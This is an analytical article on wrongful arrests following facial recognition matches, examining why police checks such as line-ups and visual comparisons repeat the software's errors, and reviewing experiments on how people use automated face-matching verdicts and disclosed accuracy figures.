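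In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report that Choudhury, the arrested man, described the man in the video as about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. Choudhury has a beard. He offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they held him for nearly ten hours. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they had known he wasn't the suspect once they had looked at the footage and his picture.

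The force has apologised for the distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying it rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. It also told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". He is claiming damages for false imprisonment, among other things.

If Choudhury's account is right, two sets of officers compared him with the same burglar and disagreed. They may have been looking at different pictures of him. The police database held his photograph from an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, when he was about 21 and may have looked more like a man of 18. In any case, the first officers could reasonably say that they had followed the guidance, because they compared the faces themselves rather than taking the match as fact, and they agreed with the software.

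### Arrests without corroboration

Wrongful arrests that become news are a poor sample of police work, but a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 looked at arrests more generally. The Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests that followed a match. Records from 17 of those departments had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

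This is the best evidence that officers often disregard warnings, because the reporters did not choose arrests based on whether they had gone wrong, but it is still rough. A department that made one uncorroborated arrest in 200 counts the same as a department that never checks anything, so the figures don't show what share of arrests lacked corroboration. Departments that keep detailed records and hand them over may also differ from the rest. Most of the departments declined to answer questions, and some denied arresting anyone based on AI alone. Others argued that officers can judge whether two photographs show the same person.

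Florence, Kentucky, had four such arrests. One of the four pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the article appeared. The local prosecutor said "we have to allow officers to use common sense". Alain Vizcay Osorio may have been one of the three. Florence police arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque.

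Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. According to his complaint, department policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads, not to establish identity on its own. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to think that Osorio's warrant would not have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at his suspect. At this stage, he refused to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

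A judge who rules on a request to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so nobody has yet established what Kilmer did. Other courts may also disagree with a trial court's ruling, and much depends on what counts as corroboration. In August 2025 another federal judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her photograph from a line-up after the face search. The judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer said he would appeal. Going by these two rulings, an officer who has only a match is at legal risk, while one who adds a line-up may be safe, even though a line-up built around a lookalike adds little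 evidence.

### No officer had an error rate

There is no sign that an officer in any of these cases received a numerical error rate. The officers had a general warning, a score or nothing.

| Person arrested | What police knew about errors | Evidence against the match | What police added to the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Warning on the lead report and in policy | Missing from one algorithm's list | Line-up |
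| Christopher Gatlin | Warning in city policy | Face mostly covered, no link to the scene | Line-up |
| Kimberlee Williams | Nothing, and in two counties no mention of software | Lived in Oklahoma | Detectives' own comparison |
| Robert Dillon | "93%" score, warning in policy | Lived 300 miles away, suspect a "regular" | Line-up |
| Angela Lipps | "Similar features", no policy (alleged) | Lived in Tennessee, different build and tattoos | Detective's own comparison |
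| Alvi Choudhury | Warning in national guidance | Beard, looked older, meetings elsewhere | Officers' own comparison |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Warning in policy (alleged) | Not at the bank at the time | Nothing (alleged) |

One reason is that nobody had a suitable error rate to give them. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Washington Post that there has been no independent, real-world test of the technology as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Police came closest to having such a rate in Choudhury's case. A month before his arrest, the British government had published test results for the police software, including a false positive rate for Asian faces, but there is no indication that the arresting officers knew of them.

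When people have no error rate, they describe the strength of a match by comparison. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match a strong clue. Wessler, interviewed by A&E, compared it to an anonymous tip, which police would do "all kinds of things" to corroborate. An officer who saw a match as a strong clue would probably check it much less than one who saw it as an anonymous tip, and the general warnings are compatible with both views.

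The cases give some reason to doubt that a disclosed error rate would have changed what police did. In six of the seven cases, police added something to the match, so they could say that they hadn't relied on software alone. Coulson, O'Connell and the Thames Valley officers all explained their actions by what they had seen in the photographs. An officer who thinks he has recognised a man with his own eyes may consider the software's error rate irrelevant. A figure for how often officers themselves wrongly accept a lookalike would be more relevant to that belief.

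Police have also made arrests despite evidence far more specific than an average error rate. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery in which DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. The Washington Post describes the police as disregarding that evidence, while Yu and Wessler write that the police didn't wait for the results. Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

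On the other hand, contrary evidence tends to turn up after an officer has settled on a suspect. O'Connell was already "convinced" on the afternoon the email arrived, before he had asked for the plate search. An error rate printed next to the match would reach the officer earlier, when it might still affect how much checking he thought necessary. If the email to O'Connell had read "93 percent similarity; about one lead in three from searches like this is correct", he might have taken the manager's remark more seriously. The record of these arrests can't settle that, because no officer received such a message.

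### What the arrests can prove

The cases show that a general warning doesn't reliably prevent a wrongful arrest. Wessler makes the stronger claim that warnings don't work. The arrests alone can't establish that, since we know about them only because they went wrong.

Suppose officers in one state receive 1,000 wrong leads a year and, without a warning, would arrest 100 of the people named. With a warning, they are more careful and arrest ten. The warning has prevented 90 wrongful arrests, but all ten remaining files show an officer who had a warning and went ahead. If the warning had no effect, there would be 100 such files, and each would look the same. An outsider who hears of ten cases can't tell whether there were ten in total or 100, and doesn't hear about the leads that officers dropped.

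The count of known cases is not much help. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) puts it at 15 in the United States by June 2026. The most recent was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after a wrong result in an auto theft case. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which had sent the "93% match" email about Dillon, was responsible for that arrest too. The 15 do not include Osorio or Vernau. The Washington Post counted Vernau, but the ACLU presumably left him out because the software had identified him correctly. Including both men brings the total to 17.

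The true number is probably higher, perhaps much higher. Police complaints often state only that someone "has been identified", and as of January 2025 only seven states had a law that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose a face search. Cases can also take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years and Gatlin's more than three, so some arrests from 2024 and 2025 are very likely still unknown to the public.

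Lists of cases rarely include those in which an officer ignored a warning and the match was right, or seemed to be. One example is the Florence theft case, in which the suspect pleaded guilty. In Ohio, police obtained a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert after a match from Clearview AI, whose results carry a disclaimer that they are not reliable identifications. Police found evidence in his house, and he faced a murder charge. According to the ACLU of Ohio, a trial judge threw out that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. The case is known because Tolbert's lawyers challenged the warrant, and without that challenge it would have looked like a success for the software.

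Measuring how often officers heed a warning would require the number of searches, the number that produced a lead, what officers did with each lead, and which leads were correct. The public figures cover only parts of this. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations over four years from departments in 15 states, and found that hundreds of people had been arrested. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against 19 million custody photographs. Thames Valley's live cameras, which scan passers-by for wanted people, had captured around 100,000 faces and led to six arrests by early 2026. Those figures omit how many alerts officers looked at and dismissed.

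Fargo's new policy would fill part of the gap. It requires officers to log the number of leads, and it requires a monthly review of every use and of how the case turned out. It doesn't require the department to publish any of this. Even with the full log, usually nobody would find out whether a lead that an officer dropped was right.

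## Why do follow-up checks often repeat the system's mistake?

In most of these cases, police followed the warnings and looked for evidence to support the match. They usually held a line-up or compared two photographs themselves, but both are weak tests of the match because they also rely on resemblance.

A follow-up check helps only if it could have come out differently. Its likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the result is when the match is right and when it is wrong, measures how much it helps. To use invented numbers, suppose phone records would place the culprit near the crime 90% of the time and an innocent lookalike 1% of the time. Records that place the suspect there would multiply the odds that the match is right by 90. A colleague who glances at the two photographs is a much weaker check, because the software chose the suspect for his looks. She might say "same man" 95%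 of the time when the match is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, so her agreement would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. Detroit's 2019 policy required only "further investigation", which an officer could truthfully report after either check.

### How a lookalike gets into a line-up

Suppose the culprit isn't in the database. The software still ranks everyone in it by resemblance to the person in the image, and an analyst picks the candidate who looks most like that person. A detective puts the candidate's photograph beside five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent, and shows all six to a witness who remembers the culprit imperfectly. The candidate was chosen from perhaps millions of people for resembling the culprit, while the fillers usually came from a much smaller pool. If the witness picks the face closest to her memory, she will probably pick the software's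 candidate.

A line-up is a much better check on a fingerprint lead than on a facial recognition lead, which is chosen for its resemblance to the culprit. Psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, points out that when a fingerprint leads police to an innocent man, there is no reason for his face to resemble the culprit's. Leads based on appearance led to mistakes long before police used facial recognition software. One victim wrongly identified Thomas Haynesworth on the street, and four others then picked him out of police line-ups. All five may have been responding to the same resemblance.

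Some line-ups don't test a witness's memory. The woman who picked out Robert Williams was a security guard who had not seen the theft. Garvie (2023), writing for an association of American defence lawyers, notes that detectives had her watch the video and then look at the photographs. She was repeating the comparison that the software and the state's analyst had already made.

### An experiment with computer-selected lookalikes

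Argueta and colleagues tested whether larger databases lead to more mistaken identifications. Each of their 104 participants studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other people. After a minute's break, they viewed a line-up of six photographs one at a time and said whether each was the man. Some line-ups included him. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger from a set of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs.

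| Sixth person in the line-up | Participants who picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

A pick therefore multiplies the odds that the suspect is the right man by nearly 7 if he came from the smallest set, but by only about 2.7 if he came from the largest. In the million-person search worked out earlier, 32 percent of candidates were right. A pick by a witness like these participants would raise that to about 56 percent, so an officer who had both a match and a line-up pick would still be wrong almost half the time.

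The smaller sets did little harm, probably because the fillers also resembled the target. They were the 21st to 25th most similar people in the set of 5,000. The lookalike from 500 images attracted only slightly more picks than the average filler, while the one from 24,000 attracted more than twice as many. Police who choose fillers less carefully could see a strong effect even with a small database.

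The experiment is only a rough guide to real cases. Its participants were students who had just spent several minutes looking at good photographs, while a real witness may have glimpsed a stranger weeks earlier. The line-ups that included the right man also used a slightly different set of targets from the line-ups that included the closest lookalikes. On the other hand, police often search far larger databases, so their lookalikes should be closer.

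Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is thinner. Average confidence among people who picked someone was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and the difference between the largest and smallest could easily be chance. Those who chose from line-ups containing the right man averaged 7.5, so confidence was still somewhat informative.

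### Whether the warning or the procedure is at fault

Wessler argues that warnings can fail even when officers heed them, because those officers often go straight to a line-up, which compounds the unreliability of the search. In the Detroit arrests of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, police obtained warrants with only a false match and a witness who picked the matched person. He concludes that the law should strictly limit police access to the technology, preferably through bans, which more than 20 American jurisdictions had adopted by April 2024.

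Police have replied that officers followed a bad procedure. After Woodruff's arrest became public in 2023, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that moving straight from a search to a line-up can "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect". A directive from that year, summarised by Fitzgerald, bars arrests based solely on a face match and an eyewitness. McConvey (2026) takes a similar view of the Jacksonville cases in the trade press article *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blaming police for treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of investigating independently.

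Both sides accept that a search can spoil a line-up, but they disagree about whether police will follow a better rule. Wessler's evidence doesn't settle that. He shows that a vague warning can fail even when officers obey it. A warning that told them not to count a line-up as corroboration might work better, at least with officers who don't realise how weak a line-up is. It would do less for officers in a hurry to close a case. Wessler lists poor training and pressure to close cases among the possible reasons warnings fail, and says nobody knows which of them matter.

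Much of the official wording is still vague. Guidance from the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security says police should not use a face match as the "sole basis" for an identification, but a match plus a line-up meets that test. A draft guideline from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, quoted by Fitzgerald, is more specific and says officers should not corroborate a lead with eyewitness evidence alone. But the disclaimer it would attach to each lead says only that any connection to the person "must be determined through further investigation". An officer who reads only the lead report would learn no more than Detroit's officers knew in 2020. Indiana's law is stricter, since it forbids police to hold the line-up unless they have evidence against the suspect besides the match.

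### The officer's own comparison

Thames Valley Police defended the arrest of Alvi Choudhury by saying that it rested on officers' own visual assessment after the software's match. This check has some value because it can reject a wrong match, and Choudhury says the officers who interviewed him could see he wasn't the burglar. But the arresting officers were assessing whether two faces looked alike, as the software had already done, and they knew its result.

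In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers compared faces without knowing the software's answer. When they said "same" to the hardest pairs, the odds that the match was correct only roughly tripled. Police officers may not do much better, because an arresting officer probably has less practice than the professional reviewers in a 2018 test by Heyer and colleagues, which Fitzgerald cites. Reviewers who compared up to ten faces a day made errors 24 percent of the time, while those who compared more than fifty made errors 10 percent of the time.

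People may also rely on the wrong features. Argueta and colleagues noticed that participants often used hairstyle to match faces and sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a man because his hair had changed. Choudhury said curly hair was the only thing he shared with the man in the video.

Human reviewers and software can also make mistakes about the same people. The British tests published a month before his arrest found a false positive rate of 4.0 percent for Asian faces and 0.04 percent for white faces at certain settings, according to Wilding and Booth. People tend to be worse at telling apart faces of another race. If the officers who review matches are mostly white, they will tend to be worse at checking Asian faces, which the software also falsely matched more often.

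### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners have faced the same problem. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. The FBI matched it to the wrong man, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a review published in 2006.

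Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features of the print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. He decided that the fourth of 20 candidates on one list was the source, and stopped comparing the others. At that point he had only an identification number. It belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager.

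Michael Wieners, one of the unit's chiefs, viewed the two prints on Green's screen and thought the comparison looked good. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match, so Wieners asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who agreed. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One was troubled by an area at the upper left of the print that didn't fit Mayfield's finger, but he had little time and may have mentioned this to Green only in passing. Wieners said the same area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

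Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their comparison was negative. Two days later, FBI laboratory staff still did not know why the Spanish examiners disagreed, but they told the FBI's counterterrorism division that they were "absolutely confident" in the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Kenneth Moses, an expert selected by Mayfield's lawyers, also agreed with the identification. The FBI withdrew it only after Spanish police had matched the print to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to a later report by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI apologised to him and his family.

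The review's analysis, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, starts with the search. The software is designed to find the true source if it is in the database, but it also finds the closest wrong prints, which are the ones most likely to confuse an examiner. As many as ten features of the print from Madrid fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. Ken Smith, who served for 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications, told the reviewers that he had seen 25 to 30, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. (He gave no figure for how many correct identifications came from such searches, so this doesn't tell us how much riskier they are.)

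After looking at Mayfield's prints, Green changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked for the search, each time making it a closer fit to Mayfield's. A comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that his original reading had been correct for four of those five. He also saw five features that did not exist, which raised the apparent agreement from ten points to fifteen. The reviewers call this circular reasoning, since Green found some of the fifteen points only because he already thought the prints matched.

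The FBI brought in a panel of fingerprint experts, which concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. The panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided.

### What the order of a list does

A computer's ranking can influence an examiner even before a colleague's verdict does. In an experiment published in 2012, Dror and colleagues added 3,680 candidate lists, with 55,200 comparisons in all, to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to miss the match in some positions than in others, and their false identifications tended to involve prints near the top of the list. They made these false identifications even when the matching print was further down.

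In ordinary work, examiners can reasonably look harder at the top candidate, because good software usually puts the right print there. But an examiner who accepts a top-ranked print on weaker evidence is partly repeating the software's result instead of checking it. The ranking can't fully explain the Mayfield error, because the software ranked three other candidates above him.

### When examiners work separately

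Examiners who work separately rarely make the same false identification. The Mayfield case led the FBI to support a large test of examiners' accuracy. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the test, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The non-matching pairs came from difficult searches of the FBI's database, which by then covered more than 58 million people, so they included close non-matches like the one that had misled Green.

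The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1 percent. No two examiners made the same error. Of the 30 examiners who gave a decision on one of the pairs, 24 correctly ruled out a match and one declared an identification. Ulery and colleagues infer that blind verification would have caught all six errors. The examiners missed 7.5 percent of true matches, a much higher error rate, and a second examiner would have caught most of those misses as well.

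The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) explains that examiners in the study did not verify each other's work. The researchers compared their answers afterwards instead. The examiners also knew they were taking a test, had several weeks to finish it and faced none of the pressure of a terrorism case. Ulery and colleagues add that a verifier who sees only identifications can guess what the first examiner decided, so a laboratory would have to send other conclusions for verification too.

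(The same article misstates the error rate. It says that one in every 1,000 identifications was wrong, but the 0.1 percent is the share of different-finger pairs that examiners wrongly identified. About 0.2 percent of identifications were wrong, in a test where roughly two-thirds of the pairs were true matches.)

At the study's error rate, the chance that Massey, Wieners and Moses would all independently repeat Green's mistake is about three in a billion. Something they shared must have misled them, either the unusual resemblance between the prints or the knowledge that Green had declared a match. The 2011 results suggest that Green's verdict mattered a good deal, because close resemblance alone never led two examiners to the same false identification. But the test had only 224 non-matching pairs, and perhaps none was as confusing as Mayfield's print.

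Blind verification would probably help less with faces. Edakoth's volunteers accepted 21 percent of the hardest false pairs. An equally accurate second reviewer would therefore repeat about one in five of those mistakes even without knowing the first verdict, and more if some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. Trained reviewers should do better, but a detective with a face match would usually learn more from evidence unrelated to appearance, such as the bank records that placed Angela Lipps in Tennessee.

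## How well do people check a face match when they know the system's accuracy?

None of the officers in the wrongful arrests seem to have known how often face recognition software gets a match wrong. In a typical laboratory experiment, by contrast, psychologists tell a volunteer how often a face recognition system is right. The volunteer then looks at two photographs, sees the system's answer of "same" or "different", and gives a final answer. Most volunteers are more accurate with the system's help than without it, but less accurate than if they had copied its answer every time. They also fail to correct many of its errors.

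### What reviewers can do without advice

An accuracy figure doesn't show which matches are wrong, so reviewers have to compare the faces themselves. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this ability on real passport applications in Australia. Software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like the applicant's. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant in half of these lists, and participants had to find it or say that it wasn't there.

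In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45 percent of adult applicants and 39 percent of children. They would have scored 50 percent by saying "not there" every time. In the second experiment, 24 passport staff, who checked lists like these at work, scored 48.1 percent, while 48 untrained people scored 47.6 percent. Staff with long service did no better than newcomers.

Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their working day comparing faces, scored 69.1 percent. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often. White and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from training, feedback at work or natural talent.

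The test was hard partly because the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average, and partly because the software found close lookalikes. White and colleagues describe an older experiment that used smaller sets of faces and photographs taken on the same day. People in that experiment made errors on about 30 percent of line-ups.

Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues also worked without advice, and they accepted 21 percent of the false matches from strict thresholds but only 8.5 percent of those from lenient ones. Their sensitivity was 1.81 in the most lenient band and 1.70 in the middle band, and almost all of the drop came in the strictest band. Sensitivity also depended on which company's algorithm had produced the false matches. In the strictest band, it was 1.44 for one algorithm's false matches and 1.06 for another's, although the four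 algorithms were about equally accurate.

The 21 percent figure comes from only nine distinct pairs of faces, so another nine might give a noticeably different result. The volunteers also saw three pairs showing different people for every pair showing the same person, which may have made them more inclined to say "different".

Stricter thresholds are still worth having. Moving from the lenient band to the strict one cuts the number of false matches about a hundredfold, while reviewers accept about two and a half times as large a share of those that remain. About 40 times fewer false matches therefore get past both the software and the reviewer. But an organisation that tests its reviewers on errors from a lenient setting and then tightens it will overestimate what share of the remaining errors they catch.

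### When the system is right 92.3 percent of the time

The 129 American adults in Hua and colleagues' experiment knew that the system was right on 92.3 percent of trials. For each pair of faces, they gave a first answer and marked it "definitely", "probably" or "guess", then saw the system's verdict beside it and gave a final answer. A real face recognition network had judged all 78 pairs correctly, so the researchers introduced errors by reversing its verdicts on six pairs that scored near its threshold.

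The system's help raised average accuracy from 65.3 percent on people's first answers to 78.9 percent on their final ones, and it helped more when people had less time. Accuracy rose from 62.8 to 77.6 percent when the faces stayed on screen for two seconds, and from 67.6 to 79.8 percent when they stayed for ten. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, the researchers saw the same pattern, but it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

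The system's verdict made people less accurate on the six pairs it got wrong. Their accuracy fell by 44 percent of its starting level at two seconds, 45 percent at five and 31 percent at ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so this is at most weak evidence that hurried people are easier to mislead.

The researchers also counted how often people switched to the system's answer.

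| Confidence in first answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% (705 of 2,368) | 33% (72 of 218) |
| Probably | 16% (594 of 3,703) | 15% (51 of 331) |
| Definitely | 6.7% (214 of 3,217) | 6.7% (15 of 225) |

The switching rates in the two columns are almost the same, but their denominators include every trial at that level of confidence, even those on which the participant already agreed with the system. Participants could switch only when their first answer conflicted with the system's verdict, which the published figures imply happened with about 33 percent of the right verdicts and 45 percent of the wrong ones. In those conflicts, they switched about 49 percent of the time when the system was right and about 40 percent when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to keep their own answer, but not much.

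Participants should have deferred to the system far more often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, they should have overruled it only on evidence more than 12 times as likely when the system was wrong as when it was right. A conflicting first answer was only about 1.4 times as likely, occurring 45 percent of the time when the system was wrong and 33 percent when it was right. The system was right in nine out of ten conflicts, and in at least four out of five even when participants felt sure of their first answer. They would therefore have scored highest by copying every verdict.

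The advice changes if a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection. Participants should then have rejected every "same" verdict that contradicted their first answer, because 10 × 1.4 is more than 12. This assumes that a conflict is as strong a sign of error for "same" verdicts as for verdicts in general. The experiment gave participants no reason to weigh false acceptances that heavily.

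Participants' final answers agreed with nearly three-quarters of the system's errors. In about three out of four of these cases, they had made the same mistake before they saw the system's answer. Automation bias can explain only the remaining quarter, in which people abandoned a correct answer. In the other cases, the system just confirmed what people already thought, much as the Detroit analyst and the detectives saw the same resemblance that the software had found.

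### More trust, more accuracy and fewer errors caught

People did much better in an experiment that let them keep looking at the faces. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 Americans judge 40 pairs alone and another 40 with verdicts from a system that was right 95 percent of the time. Participants knew this figure, and the researchers excluded the few who could not pick it out at the end. Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2 percent alone to 91.3 percent with the system.

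Each participant saw two wrong verdicts. Without a verdict, people judged the same pairs correctly 78 percent of the time, close to their average for all pairs, so these faces were not unusually hard for humans to compare. With the wrong verdict shown, they were right only about 55 percent of the time, and the advice caused most of that drop.

The two experiments can be compared by how often people's final answers went against the system.

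| | Hua and colleagues | Carragher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system, as disclosed | 92.3% | 95% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 65.3% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of people with the system | 78.9% | 91.3% |
| Right verdicts that people overruled | 17% | 7% |
| Wrong verdicts that people overruled | 27% | 55% |
| How many times likelier an overruling was when the system was wrong | 1.6 | 8 |
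| How many times likelier it needed to be | 12 | 19 |

People in the second experiment were much better at judging when to overrule the system, but they still did it too often. They rejected about half of its errors, but most of the verdicts they rejected were right, because the system made so few errors. They may have done better because the faces stayed on the screen, the pairs were easier, and the system's errors involved faces that people could usually tell apart.

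Before the second half of the task, Carragher and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who said no improved by 6.25. But the trusting group caught an average of 1.06 of the system's two errors, compared with 1.33 for the others. When a system is usually right, reviewers who trust it score higher but catch fewer of its errors. Carragher and colleagues therefore argue that a reviewer using the system should be compared with the system alone.

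Of the 160 participants, 86 were less accurate than the system alone, 37 matched it and 37 did better, including 15 with perfect scores. Without the system, those 15 were 86 percent accurate, only slightly better than average. Some were probably lucky, since a perfect score required correcting only two errors by the system. Of the 37 who matched the system, only eight copied every verdict. Another eight corrected both of its errors but also overruled two correct verdicts.

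Participants generally remembered and believed the figure. Their median estimate of the system's accuracy was 95 percent, although a sceptical minority pulled the average down to 88. They estimated their own accuracy at 64 percent, well below what it really was. Yet they expected to score only 81.5 percent with the system's help, and 127 of the 160 expected to score less than 95. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may set a stated probability aside when they judge a single case. Someone who thinks she can see that two noses differ may not feel that a 95 percent average applies to that pair of faces.

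### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Some experiments give people a general warning instead of an accuracy figure. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three of these, each with 30 students and 210 pairs of faces. Each pair had a label, which was right for 60 percent of pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest. The students knew only that most labels were correct and some were not. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to how alike the faces were, so the wrongly labelled pairs were no harder than the others.

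In the first experiment, the researchers asked students to ignore the labels. Their accuracy on pairs of the same person was still 81 percent when the label was right and 72 percent when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, it was 69 and 61 percent.

In the second experiment, students had to check each pair carefully before deciding. The labels then had more influence. Wrong labels cut accuracy from 85 to 66 percent for pairs of the same person, and from 70 to 48 percent for pairs of different people. An instruction to check the system's answer also draws attention to that answer, which may be why it didn't protect them.

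The third experiment is the most relevant to systems that rarely fail. Students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the task, and during the first third they also learned after each pair whether their answer was right. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, they lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and 39 points for pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is rough, because each student saw only one pair of different people wrongly labeled "same". The experiment also can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the long run of correct labels.

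### Rare mismatches and visible scores

Most face-matching experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatching pairs, but at a border nearly every traveller carries their own passport. When mismatches are rare, people miss more of them. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches when 50% of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when 10% were.

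Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether a very accurate system would help. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches, and told them roughly what share were mismatches and that the system was over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. Participants rated each pair first without the system's output and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

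The system was right about all 160 pairs, so anyone who copied its answers would have got every pair right, but nobody did. Both groups' sensitivity improved by about the same amount, but the group without scores answered "match" more readily and so missed more mismatches.

Mueller and colleagues describe this as a bias that bare verdicts can cause. Their third experiment suggests a different reading. It had 111 people judge the same faces with no system at all, and they leaned towards "match" about as much as the people who saw bare verdicts. The people who saw scores leaned less than either. It seems that the mix of faces creates the bias and the score reduces it. (The bias is not foolish in itself. When nine pairs in ten match and both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer should lean towards "match". A border officer has reason to lean the other way, because letting in an impostor is worse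 than delaying a traveller.)

People also used the score sensibly, moving further towards the system's answer when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close. Without scores, they moved by about the same amount for every pair. A score can therefore show people which verdicts most deserve doubt, which an error rate can't do. But this system made no errors, so the experiment doesn't show that scores help people catch them.

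Scores may be less useful on a long candidate list. The Italian police system, SARI, always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, and police sometimes tell officers to ignore the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues imitated this system with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026). Each participant completed ten trials, studying a face for five seconds and then looking for it among 50 candidates. They could bring the original face back to compare. The right person was absent from five of the ten lists. Some participants saw no percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them.

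When the right person was absent, participants wrongly picked somebody from 31 percent of lists without percentages, 38 percent of lists with percentages, and 40 percent when told to ignore the percentages. These differences could easily be due to chance. The gap was widest when candidates appeared one at a time, with wrong picks from 24 percent of lists without percentages, 44 percent with them, and 52 percent with the instruction to ignore them. When candidates appeared several at a time in a grid, participants told to ignore the percentages made slightly fewer wrong picks.

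Naser and colleagues conclude that percentages might harm accuracy in some layouts. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because each combination of layout and instruction had only 20 people and the pattern across layouts was not statistically significant. The researchers also note that nobody knows whether participants used the percentages.

### What these experiments can't isolate

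Carragher and Mueller, like Hua, gave every participant within each experiment the same accuracy figure, so their results can't show how the figure affected people's decisions. Participants who were told that a system was right 92.3 percent of the time deferred to it in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. They might have deferred more often, less often or equally often without the figure.

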